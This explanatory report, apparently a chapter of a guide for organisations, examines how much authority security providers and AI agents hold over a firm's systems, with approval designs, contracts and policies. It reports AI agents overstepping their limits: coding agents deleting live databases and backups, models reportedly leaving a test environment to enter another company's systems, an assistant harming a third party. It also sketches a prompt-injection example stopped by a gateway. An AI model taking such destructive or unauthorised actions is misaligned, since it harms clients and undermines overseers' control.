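Sophos, another security company, sells a managed service in which its staff watch a client's systems and respond to attacks. Sophos' *MDR threat response* sets out three modes. In Notify Only, Sophos reports what it sees but cannot contain threats. In Collaborate, it investigates and recommends a response, but needs the client's written authorisation before it acts. In Authorize, it contains the threat and informs the client afterwards. For clients on its fuller plan, it also removes the threat.

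Collaborate has an optional setting that lets Sophos proceed as if the client had chosen Authorize when it has called every contact on the client's list and received no acknowledgement.

At ten past two on the 28th, under Notify Only, Sophos would send Larkfield a message that nobody reads until morning. Under Authorize, Sophos would disable the payment account and then explain. Under Collaborate with the optional setting, Sophos would start calling Larkfield's contacts. If Larkfield lists three contacts and each call takes five minutes, 15 minutes could pass before anyone acts. Going by Sophos' wording, it would be worse if a manager answered, said he needed to check and fell asleep again. Sophos would have its acknowledgement, so the setting would not apply, but it would not have written authorisation. Larkfield should agree in advance what happens in that case.

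These modes give authority to Sophos' analysts, not to software. When Larkfield chooses Authorize, a Sophos analyst judges each case instead of Larkfield, with the same automation bias that affects any analyst who reads a machine's suggestion. Defender's attack disruption, by contrast, acts before anyone at either company looks at the case. A client that has chosen full authority should therefore ask its provider whether that authority covers software acting without an analyst.

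A single mode for the whole company also may not suit every system. By the threshold calculation, Larkfield would want Authorize for its laptops and something slower, or at least milder, for the payment account. Sophos lets clients put sensitive devices in a separate group and turn off its remote access to them. That helps with the payroll server but not with the payment account, which is not a device. If the client enables it, Sophos can also act on Microsoft 365 accounts, and in Authorize mode its analysts do so immediately. The client's decision whether to connect Microsoft 365 may matter more than its choice of mode.

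Sophos strongly recommends Authorize or Collaborate and advises against using Notify Only for long. It has a commercial interest in doing more of the work, but the advice is sound for a company with no staff on duty at night. A company with its own night staff loses less by keeping the decision in-house.

### Two deleted databases

Coding agents, which write and change software for developers, have caused some of the best-documented damage. They often have the same power to change live systems as an agent that patches a client's servers, though they are not security products.

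PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's live database and backups in nine seconds with a single call to Railway, the company's cloud provider. Rental companies lost reservations, and some could not find the records of customers who were at the counter.

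Almost everything known about the cause comes from posts by the founder, Jer Crane. The agent was doing a routine task when it found a login credential that did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume that it assumed belonged only to the test system, but the volume also held live data. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* reports that the agent used an access token it had found elsewhere in the system, while Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reports that PocketOS had given the agent access to Railway. In both accounts, the credential allowed deletion and Railway's software did not require confirmation.

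The agent later wrote that it had guessed instead of checking. Many news reports featured this confession, but a language model asked to explain a mistake will write a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. The lack of a confirmation step and the location of the backups are better evidence, because engineers can check both.

The outage lasted more than 30 hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems*. PocketOS first restored a backup with large gaps in the data. Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* reports that the company recovered its data two days after the deletion. Both accounts can be true if the full recovery came later.

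In the other case, from July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, according to the Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), whose title quotes the agent (Antipov, 2026). Backups restored only part of the data. Antipov presents the loss as a lesson in the consequences of giving an agent unlimited rights.

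Both agents confused a test system with a live one and could delete the live data. A more capable model might make this mistake less often, but Claude Opus 5, which is newer than the model at PocketOS, also made it. Separate credentials for the test system would have prevented both losses, even if the agents had made the same mistake. Backups that the agent could not reach would have made recovery at PocketOS much easier.

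An agent that patches Larkfield's payroll server needs to replace program files and restart the machine. Patching doesn't require deleting the salary database, so Larkfield can withhold that permission without slowing updates.

Nobody knows how common such accidents are. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Calculating a rate would also require a count of the tasks that agents completed safely. Cyera sells protection against this kind of damage. In several other incidents in 2026, agents acted outside their permitted scope. In one, OpenAI models left their test environment and entered the systems of the AI company Hugging Face (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026).

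### Government guidance on AI agents

The main government guidance is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It advises organisations never to give AI agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

One of its examples is an agent that installs security patches on company devices. To make this easy, the organisation lets the agent write to any part of the file system. A malicious insider then asks it to apply a patch on every device and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, although the request came from outside the privileged IT group, and so destroys records that investigators might have needed. In another example, which involves no malice, an agent told to keep a system running as much as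 possible might disable security updates because they require restarts.

Taken literally, the advice about low-risk tasks would keep agents off Larkfield's payment servers. But it does not clearly apply to Defender's attack disruption, because the guidance is mainly about agents built on large language models, while Microsoft describes attack disruption as a mixture of graph models, decision trees, neural networks and small language models. A client could follow the guidance strictly for its patching agent and still let Defender disable accounts.

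In July the Australian Signals Directorate was more encouraging, suggesting that agents could greatly strengthen cyber defence. It recommended starting with lower-risk uses and giving agents more autonomy only as confidence in them grows. It wanted people to approve high-impact or sensitive actions, and said organisations should be able to review agents' actions and reverse them where necessary. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reports that the joint guidance also keeps human approval for high-impact actions.

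Requiring approval for high-impact actions is a sensible default for patches and firewall rules, which can usually wait, but it is harder to apply during an attack. Disabling Larkfield's payment account on payday has a high impact, but so does waiting, and the July statement does not explain how to choose between them. A client could use the threshold calculation to choose, or approve a milder action in advance to reduce the conflict.

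An agent's action can also harm people who never gave it permission. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not put that customer back. The harm was small, but Larkfield's employees, clients and banks are exposed in the same way when an agent changes a system they depend on.

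### The card council's principles

The PCI Security Standards Council is more specific about which actions need approval. Its principles for AI in payment systems advise against giving AI any operation that requires someone to formally accept responsibility, such as a management approval. AI may supply information for the approval and then carry out the approved action. The principles are guidance, but they include a reminder that AI systems must comply with the Council's existing standards.

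For patches, the Council expects a responsible person to authorise the use of AI, and lets the client choose the form of approval after a risk analysis. This can be anything from approving all patching in advance to approving each system separately. Larkfield could give general approval for its laptops and require separate approval for each payment server. Under a general approval, the AI's choice to patch a particular laptop is an autonomous decision, even though a person is responsible for the arrangement.

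The Council accepts that, during an attack, AI may isolate systems, slow network traffic or take other "fail-secure" actions without direct human approval. It also warns clients to consider whether this would make their services easier to shut down, and how someone could misuse the permissions the AI needs. Enriquez's experiment shows the warning is justified.

Several of the other principles would reduce the damage from a bad action. Each AI system should have its own limited credentials, which the client can revoke, and the client should be able to disable the system easily. Logs should link each action to the AI system and to one person responsible for it, and where possible they should include the AI's instructions and reasoning. When planning for attacks, the client should also consider the AI system a possible malicious insider. At PocketOS, a credential that could not delete the live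 volume would have helped more than a record of the agent's reasoning.

The fail-secure exception suits a company whose main concern is stolen card data, since disconnecting a system usually protects the data on it. The exception is incomplete for Larkfield, because disabling the payment account counts as failing secure in the Council's sense, even on payday. Before giving any software permission to disable systems, Larkfield would have to decide which systems can safely stop and on which days of the month.

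## How organisations set and enforce the limit

Larkfield can decide which of its systems may stop and on which days, but the decision protects it only if someone writes it down and the provider's software follows it. Few security teams seem to have done this. ISC2's *Making Automated Security Decisions Defensible* (2026) draws on a workshop that ISC2, a professional body for security staff, held with its members in May 2026. Almost everyone in the group had experienced a bad outcome from a security AI system's decision. Hardly any of them could claim to have fully documented and defensible processes. Teams commonly configured their AI tools before and during deployment, but far fewer kept adjusting them afterwards.

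ISC2's public summary doesn't state how many people took part, and people who attend a workshop on AI governance have probably already had trouble with AI governance. The results suggest that written rules lag behind the tools, but they don't show how large the lag is across the industry.

### Four published policies

Some firms publish their rules. These are evidence of what a firm promises, but its staff may not follow them when busy.

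Yan Liu, a principal consultant at the assessment firm atsec, described the firm's rules on AI in Malone's interview series for the card council. AI must not replace human judgement or decision-making, and anyone who uses it is responsible for all of the resulting content. They must review the output in detail, put it through the firm's normal quality checks and record where AI helped with important work. atsec is stricter about data. Staff may not give customers' confidential data to public AI tools, even under a paid licence, and must switch off AI features built into other software.

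Nexurion (2026), a small consultancy that prepares clients for audits, gives AI models no authority to decide whether a finding is material, whether a control is in scope or whether a client is ready for an outside audit. The principal who leads the engagement makes those decisions and signs the result. Nexurion also bans AI text from everything it delivers, a stricter rule than the card council's, but it lets AI draft working notes that a practitioner then edits. A practitioner who changed only a few words of those notes before delivering them would break the ban, and the client could not tell.

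Critical Start, the managed security provider in this group, uses the slogan "Every agent proposes. A qualified human approves." According to its *SOC AI*, an analyst signs off before any action reaches a client's systems, and the client authorises sensitive containment through a phone app. But before this review, a list of trusted behaviour filters out about 99% of events. An AI agent proposes new entries for the list, and each approved entry hides every later event that matches it. If someone added "payment account logs in from abroad" after a Larkfield engineer's holiday, a thief's login from abroad the following month would raise no alert. Critical Start also advertises an average response time of under a minute, which would leave the analyst only seconds to weigh the evidence if it includes the sign-off.

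*Be clear about what the product does* comes from ComplAI, a compliance platform that does not "certify an organization", "authorize a system" or "act as an assessor". Assessors and authorising officials keep their own judgements, and the client's leadership stays accountable for its security programme. This is the clearest division of responsibility among the four, perhaps because ComplAI doesn't sell any of the decisions it leaves to others.

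| Firm | Decisions it reserves to people | Who decides | Where AI or fixed rules still have influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| atsec | Judgement in general, without a list | Whoever produced the work | Drafts and reporting tools |
| Nexurion | Materiality, scope, readiness for audit | The principal who leads the engagement | Working notes behind the final text |
| Critical Start | Verdicts on alerts, actions on clients' systems | An analyst, and the client for sensitive containment | Rules that dismiss events before anyone sees them |
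| ComplAI | Certification, assessment, authorisation | Assessors and officials outside the company | The record that those people read |

Other firms define the limit more loosely. Vanta, another compliance platform, has its project teams design human review "where necessary", so the teams judge when it is needed. CrowdStrike describes automation inside "expert-defined guardrails" combined with human accountability. Under that arrangement, people set the limits and software can act within them, so an expert might never see the case that affects Larkfield. A client should ask any provider whether a person approves each action or only the rule that permits it.

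Accountants have begun to question how much a person needs to check. In Hyperproof's *Where Humans Must Remain in the Loop of AI Automation (For Now)* (2026), a compliance platform's account of a panel discussion, Derek Danilson of the accounting firm BDO suggested that auditors who are comfortable with a client's governance of its AI may not need to look at "every single piece of AI-generated evidence". Auditors already test ordinary software that produces a report and then rely on the report. This argument is good for a tool that copies account lists but weaker for a model that judges adequacy, because testing the model's governance would not reveal how often its judgements are wrong.

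### The AI developers' own rules

A security product built on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic also has to follow that developer's usage policy. Neither policy mentions the security certification of organisations.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective from 20 November, prohibit "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The rule covers any decision, transaction or other step that materially affects someone's rights, safety, use of essential services or other important interests. OpenAI's examples of sensitive areas include critical infrastructure, employment, insurance and financial activities. Security certification is not listed, but the list is open-ended, so the rule could still apply to it.

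The effect on a person is the better test. A refused certificate harms Larkfield and affects individuals only indirectly, so an ordinary certification decision probably falls outside the rule. A verdict on a power company's safety systems would be harder to exclude. Disabling Larkfield's payment account on payday is much more likely to be covered, because it is a financial action that leaves thousands of people without wages. OpenAI does not specify whether the review must come before the action. A provider could argue that an analyst who checks each automatic lockout within minutes satisfies the rule, but a cautious provider would ask OpenAI first.

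OpenAI also forbids users from implying that an AI system holds professional credentials. A vendor that advertised its model as a licensed SOC 2 auditor would break OpenAI's terms and misstate who can issue the report.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is more specific. It requires a qualified person with authority to change a high-risk recommendation to "meaningfully review" it before anyone uses it to implement a decision. The person affected must also be told that AI was involved. The policy's high-risk areas include granting, denying or revoking a professional licence or certification. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such documents, gives the policy's effective date as 12 November 2026.

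That entry concerns people's qualifications, such as a security engineer's. Anthropic excludes "business operations that do not advise or decide about a specific individual", which covers judging Larkfield against ISO/IEC 27001. The exclusion does not cover judging one of Larkfield's employees, so if the provider used Claude, Anthropic's model, to assess whether an engineer's behaviour made him a threat, the policy's entry on evaluating workers would probably apply. A program that locks accounts after ten wrong passwords would not need the review, because Anthropic also excludes fixed rules under which the model exercises no judgement about the individual.

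Anthropic's current policy probably covers more security products than the previous one. In 2025 Anthropic applied its high-risk requirements only to outputs that consumers see, and exempted dealings between businesses. The test is now whether the decision concerns an individual, so selling the tool to another company is no longer enough to avoid the requirements.

Anthropic mainly requires authorisation for changes to a client's defences. *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* (2026) forbids agents to install monitoring software or change another person's account without authorisation, but requires no further approval for changes the owner has authorised. Larkfield's contract with its provider therefore matters more than either developer's policy. A developer can suspend a customer that breaks its rules, but that would not help an employer who had relied on a wrong certificate.

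Governments could set a wider limit. *ADR 011* (2025), a rule the Western Australian government proposed for its own use of AI, places tools that make decisions without explicit human approval among the highest risks. It expressly mentions decisions that affect security and compliance.

### The decision list and the contract

To enforce a policy through software, a firm first lists the decisions and gives each one an owner. Trend Micro, a security company, publishes such a list for its managed service. Its operations team can link alerts to incidents and add exceptions to two of its detection systems without approval. The team needs the client's approval for other actions, including disconnecting a computer, signing a user out everywhere and running a script on a client's machine. The client can make this approval automatic.

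The list classes exceptions as harmless maintenance, which is questionable. An exception makes the product ignore something, and nobody complains about a wrong one, such as a loosened firewall rule, until an attacker uses it. Many exceptions are routine, since a detection system that raises a false alarm every hour is of little use, but a client should at least receive a monthly list of them.

The contract then determines whose consent counts and what it covers. Sophos' *Managed Detection and Response and Managed Detection and Response Plus*, a service description revised in October 2026, requires each client to name a primary and an alternate contact who have the knowledge and authority to approve actions. If Larkfield bought the service through an IT supplier, the supplier would act as the contact, and someone there who doesn't know about the payment run could approve disabling the account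 it depends on.

The description also defines what a client consents to under Authorize, the mode in which it gives permission in advance. Sophos defines a response action as one it performs "manually or through Sophos's automated systems", so the client agrees to actions by software as well as by analysts. In *Sophos AI Agents*, Hovor describes the company's analysts as "firmly in control". Both statements can be true if analysts supervise the automation, but the contract would also permit an action that no analyst had considered.

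Sophos may add new response actions at its discretion, so permission that Larkfield gives in January could cover an action Sophos introduces in June. Larkfield could ask for a term that keeps new actions switched off until it approves them. Deepwatch, a competing provider, advertises automation that clients must opt into, with different rules for business hours and nights.

The contract also affects how freely a client can refuse a change. Sophos accepts no liability for damage from new or worsening malicious activity if the client has denied its request to make a change. This is fair, because Sophos cannot protect a client that forbids it to act. But a manager who knows that refusing puts the risk on her employer has a reason to approve whatever the analyst suggests.

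### Permissions and approvals

A rule that AI may only propose actions is much stronger if the AI cannot do anything else. The provider can give the model a login that only allows it to read records and write requests, and let a separate small program, often called a gateway, disable accounts. UnderDefense (2026), another managed provider, recommends a separate identity for each agent and a gateway that blocks irreversible actions. It also requires approval to disable an account, which Microsoft's Defender can do automatically.

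This separation still works if the model is wrong or an attacker has manipulated it. Suppose a thief names a file so that the model reads the name as an instruction to reopen a closed account. The model may propose reopening it, but the gateway blocks the request because nobody has approved it. A compliance platform can use the same design, letting software draft a finding while only the assessor's login can change the status to "met".

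The approval also has to fit one exact action. If a manager agrees to "isolate the suspicious laptop", she has in effect approved whichever laptop the software picks next. A tighter process runs as follows:

1. The software writes a request that states the action, the target, the evidence and a time at which the request expires.
2. The gateway calculates a fingerprint of the request, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character.
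3. A person with the right authority reads the request and approves it with her own login, and the gateway stores her approval with the fingerprint.
4. Just before acting, the gateway calculates the fingerprint again. It stops if the code differs, the request has expired or someone has already used the approval.
5. The gateway performs the action once and records the result.

hoop.dev sells a product along these lines, which pauses an agent before each critical operation, shows an engineer the context and prevents anyone from approving their own request. PurpleSec's *Human-In-The-Loop (HITL) Policy Template For AI Systems* calls for two approvals before data deletion, and does not let the people who operate the AI give the second one.

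The fingerprint proves only that the request stayed the same. Larkfield's payment run might start between the approval and the action, and a lockout that was sensible when approved would then do serious harm. A short expiry time reduces this risk, and the gateway can recheck a few conditions just before the action, such as whether a payment file is being sent.

### Records and reversals

The log has to record what information the AI had and why a person agreed with its proposal, so that the organisation can review a bad decision. Vanta says it keeps every prompt, response and use of a tool for the AI calls its customers see. Critical Start promises a record of what the agent proposed, what the analyst decided and the reason.

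For the finding on Larkfield's leavers, a useful log would contain the version of the requirement, the list of 22 names and its source, the draft, and the assessor's own reason for accepting it. A reader could then see that every name came from the personnel system. The log should also include the model's explanation of its draft, but that explanation is no more reliable than the agent's confession at PocketOS. The agent should not be able to edit the log, and the provider should mask salaries and bank details before storing prompts that contain them.

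Some actions are easier to reverse than others. Sophos has an action to reconnect an isolated computer and one to unblock a blocked file, but none to restore a deleted file. Microsoft's quarantine also deletes associated data such as registry keys (stored Windows settings), so restoring the file alone may not restore the program.

A wrong statement is harder to reverse than a wrong isolation. To withdraw a letter about Larkfield's security, the sender has to tell every recipient, and some may already have acted on it. The firm therefore needs to keep a list of recipients from the beginning. People also need a way to object that doesn't depend on their account. An engineer whom the software has locked out cannot appeal through a portal that requires her login, so the provider should give her the telephone number of someone who did not approve the lockout.

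### Five requests at one provider

Suppose Larkfield's provider is Northmoor, which also helps clients prepare for assessments. Northmoor's staff and clients send an AI assistant five requests in one week.

| Request | Owner of the decision | Approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summarise Larkfield's access policy | The Northmoor analyst who asked | None in advance; she checks it before relying on it |
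| Mark the requirement about leavers as met | The independent assessor | The assessor's own judgement on that requirement |
| Send a customer a letter stating that Larkfield complies | Larkfield's compliance director | The exact text and recipient, every time |
| Isolate a laptop | Larkfield's head of security | In advance for stated conditions; otherwise case by case |
| Exempt an engineer from multi-factor login | Larkfield's head of security | Every time, for one account, with an end date and a second approver |

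The summary poses little difficulty as long as the assessor uses it only as a reading aid. If she put it in her file in place of the policy, it would become evidence and need to be checked as evidence.

Northmoor should refuse to mark the requirement as met because it operates the link that closes Larkfield's accounts and would be judging its own work. This applies whether the request goes to its AI or to its best analyst. The AI can gather the evidence and mark it as ready for the assessor. If Larkfield were assessing itself, its compliance director would make the finding, and Northmoor's role would be the same.

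Some of the work on customer letters is routine. If a customer asks for a copy of Larkfield's certificate, a simple rule can check that the certificate is still valid and send it, because the copy makes no new claim. But a letter that answers a customer's question does make a new claim, and the assistant could get it wrong. It might turn "accounts close automatically on the last day" into "all former workers lose access on their last day", which is false for the contractor. The customer could rely on that sentence when it signs a contract. The compliance director therefore has to approve the exact wording, and the gateway should reject the letter if anyone edits it afterwards. Northmoor's own manager can sign a letter about Northmoor's service, but not one about Larkfield's compliance.

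Isolating a laptop can usually be approved in advance, because the threshold for acting is low and an analyst can reconnect the machine. The exception is the laptop of whichever engineer is running the payments on the 28th. Northmoor's software cannot identify that laptop from the login records, so Larkfield's head of security has to name the engineer each month and choose a milder response, such as blocking the laptop's connections to everything except the payment system. If the head of security forgets, the general rule applies and the laptop goes offline.

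The exemption is the most dangerous of the five, although it seems the smallest. Multi-factor login requires something besides a password, often a code from a phone. An engineer writes that she has lost her phone abroad and must fix the payment run within three hours. A thief who had stolen her password would write the same message. The assistant can confirm that she is on holiday and that the run is due, but a thief may know both facts.

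Someone has to establish who is asking, for instance by calling a colleague who can recognise her on video. Even then, Larkfield's head of security, or a deputy at night, should make the decision, because granting an exemption means accepting a risk on Larkfield's behalf, which Northmoor has no authority to do. New York's cybersecurity regulation similarly lets a covered firm's chief information security officer approve alternatives to multi-factor login in writing, and requires a review at least once a year.

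It may be better to avoid the exemption altogether. Once the colleague has recognised the engineer, Northmoor could issue a code that works for one hour, so the account never relies on a password alone. If Larkfield does grant an exemption, software should end it automatically at the stated time, because ending an exemption restores a protection and needs much less scrutiny than granting one.

### Ways around the limit

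People can follow every approval rule and still leave the decision to the AI, usually without meaning to. The most common cause is probably the number of requests. If Northmoor's assistant sends 400 requests during an eight-hour night shift, the analyst has 72 seconds for each, even if she takes no breaks and does nothing else. She will start to select them all and press "approve". Hiring more analysts would help, but so would having the assistant ask for approval less often. Northmoor could let it scan a laptop for viruses without approval, since a scan harms almost nobody, and leave the analyst more time for requests about the payment account. Supporters of more automation and supporters of careful review should both want this change.

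Software can also require blanket approval before a client can use a feature. According to Trend Micro, its evidence collection feature works only if the client has switched on automatic approval. This requirement does little harm when the feature only collects evidence, but it would be objectionable for a feature that deletes files.

Limits can also widen gradually. Vanta describes an agent that begins by recommending refunds, then approves small ones itself and later takes on more without any formal review. At Northmoor, permission to isolate laptops might extend to a test server and then to a live one, with each step looking minor. The ISC2 workshop found that teams seldom readjust their tools, which suggests that many would not notice. Widening a permission should therefore be on the list of decisions, with an owner, and every advance approval should expire after perhaps a year. UnderDefense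 advises clients to give an agent more autonomy only where its measured false alarms justify it.

Customers may act on a label such as "provisional" before anyone has decided whether the client complies. Suppose Northmoor's portal lists Larkfield as "provisionally compliant" while the assessor works through her file for six weeks. An employer's purchasing clerk sees the word "compliant", enters it in the supplier record and signs the contract. For that employer, the software has made the decision on its own, whatever the assessor later concludes. Publishing a provisional status can be honest if a named official has decided on it and its conditions are clear. Otherwise, the status should appear only in the client's own account, where customers can't see it.

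Dashboards cause the same problem for the client's managers. A green tick beside "access removal" may mean only that a program found no late closures on the list it had. ComplAI promises to label its product views so that nobody mistakes them for assessment results, a sensible rule other platforms could copy. For Larkfield, an accurate display would read "22 of 22 listed accounts closed on time; contractors not checked; no finding yet". Sales staff may resist this wording because it is less pleasing than a green tick.

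A system can also be set to proceed without approval if nobody responds in time. Sophos has an optional setting that allows it to act when none of the client's contacts responds. This is defensible during an attack because waiting can cause harm. A similar rule that treated an assessment platform's draft finding as accepted after 48 hours without an objection would be hard to defend, because leaving the finding open over a weekend would harm nobody.

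The policy may be copied from a template. Wolfia, which sells software for answering security questionnaires, offers a model answer stating that a person reviews all AI output before it takes effect. Wolfia tells users to replace every claim with what is true of their own company, but a hurried vendor could paste the answer unchanged. Wolf & Company's *What the PCI Security Standards Council’s AI Guidance Means for Assessors* advises clients to request their assessor's AI policy, which is a reasonable start and is supported by the card council's rules on disclosure and consent. Larkfield would learn more by also asking for the complete record of one finding that a person changed or rejected, with confidential details removed. If a firm has reviewed thousands of drafts and cannot produce one such record, its reviewers have probably been approving drafts without reading them.
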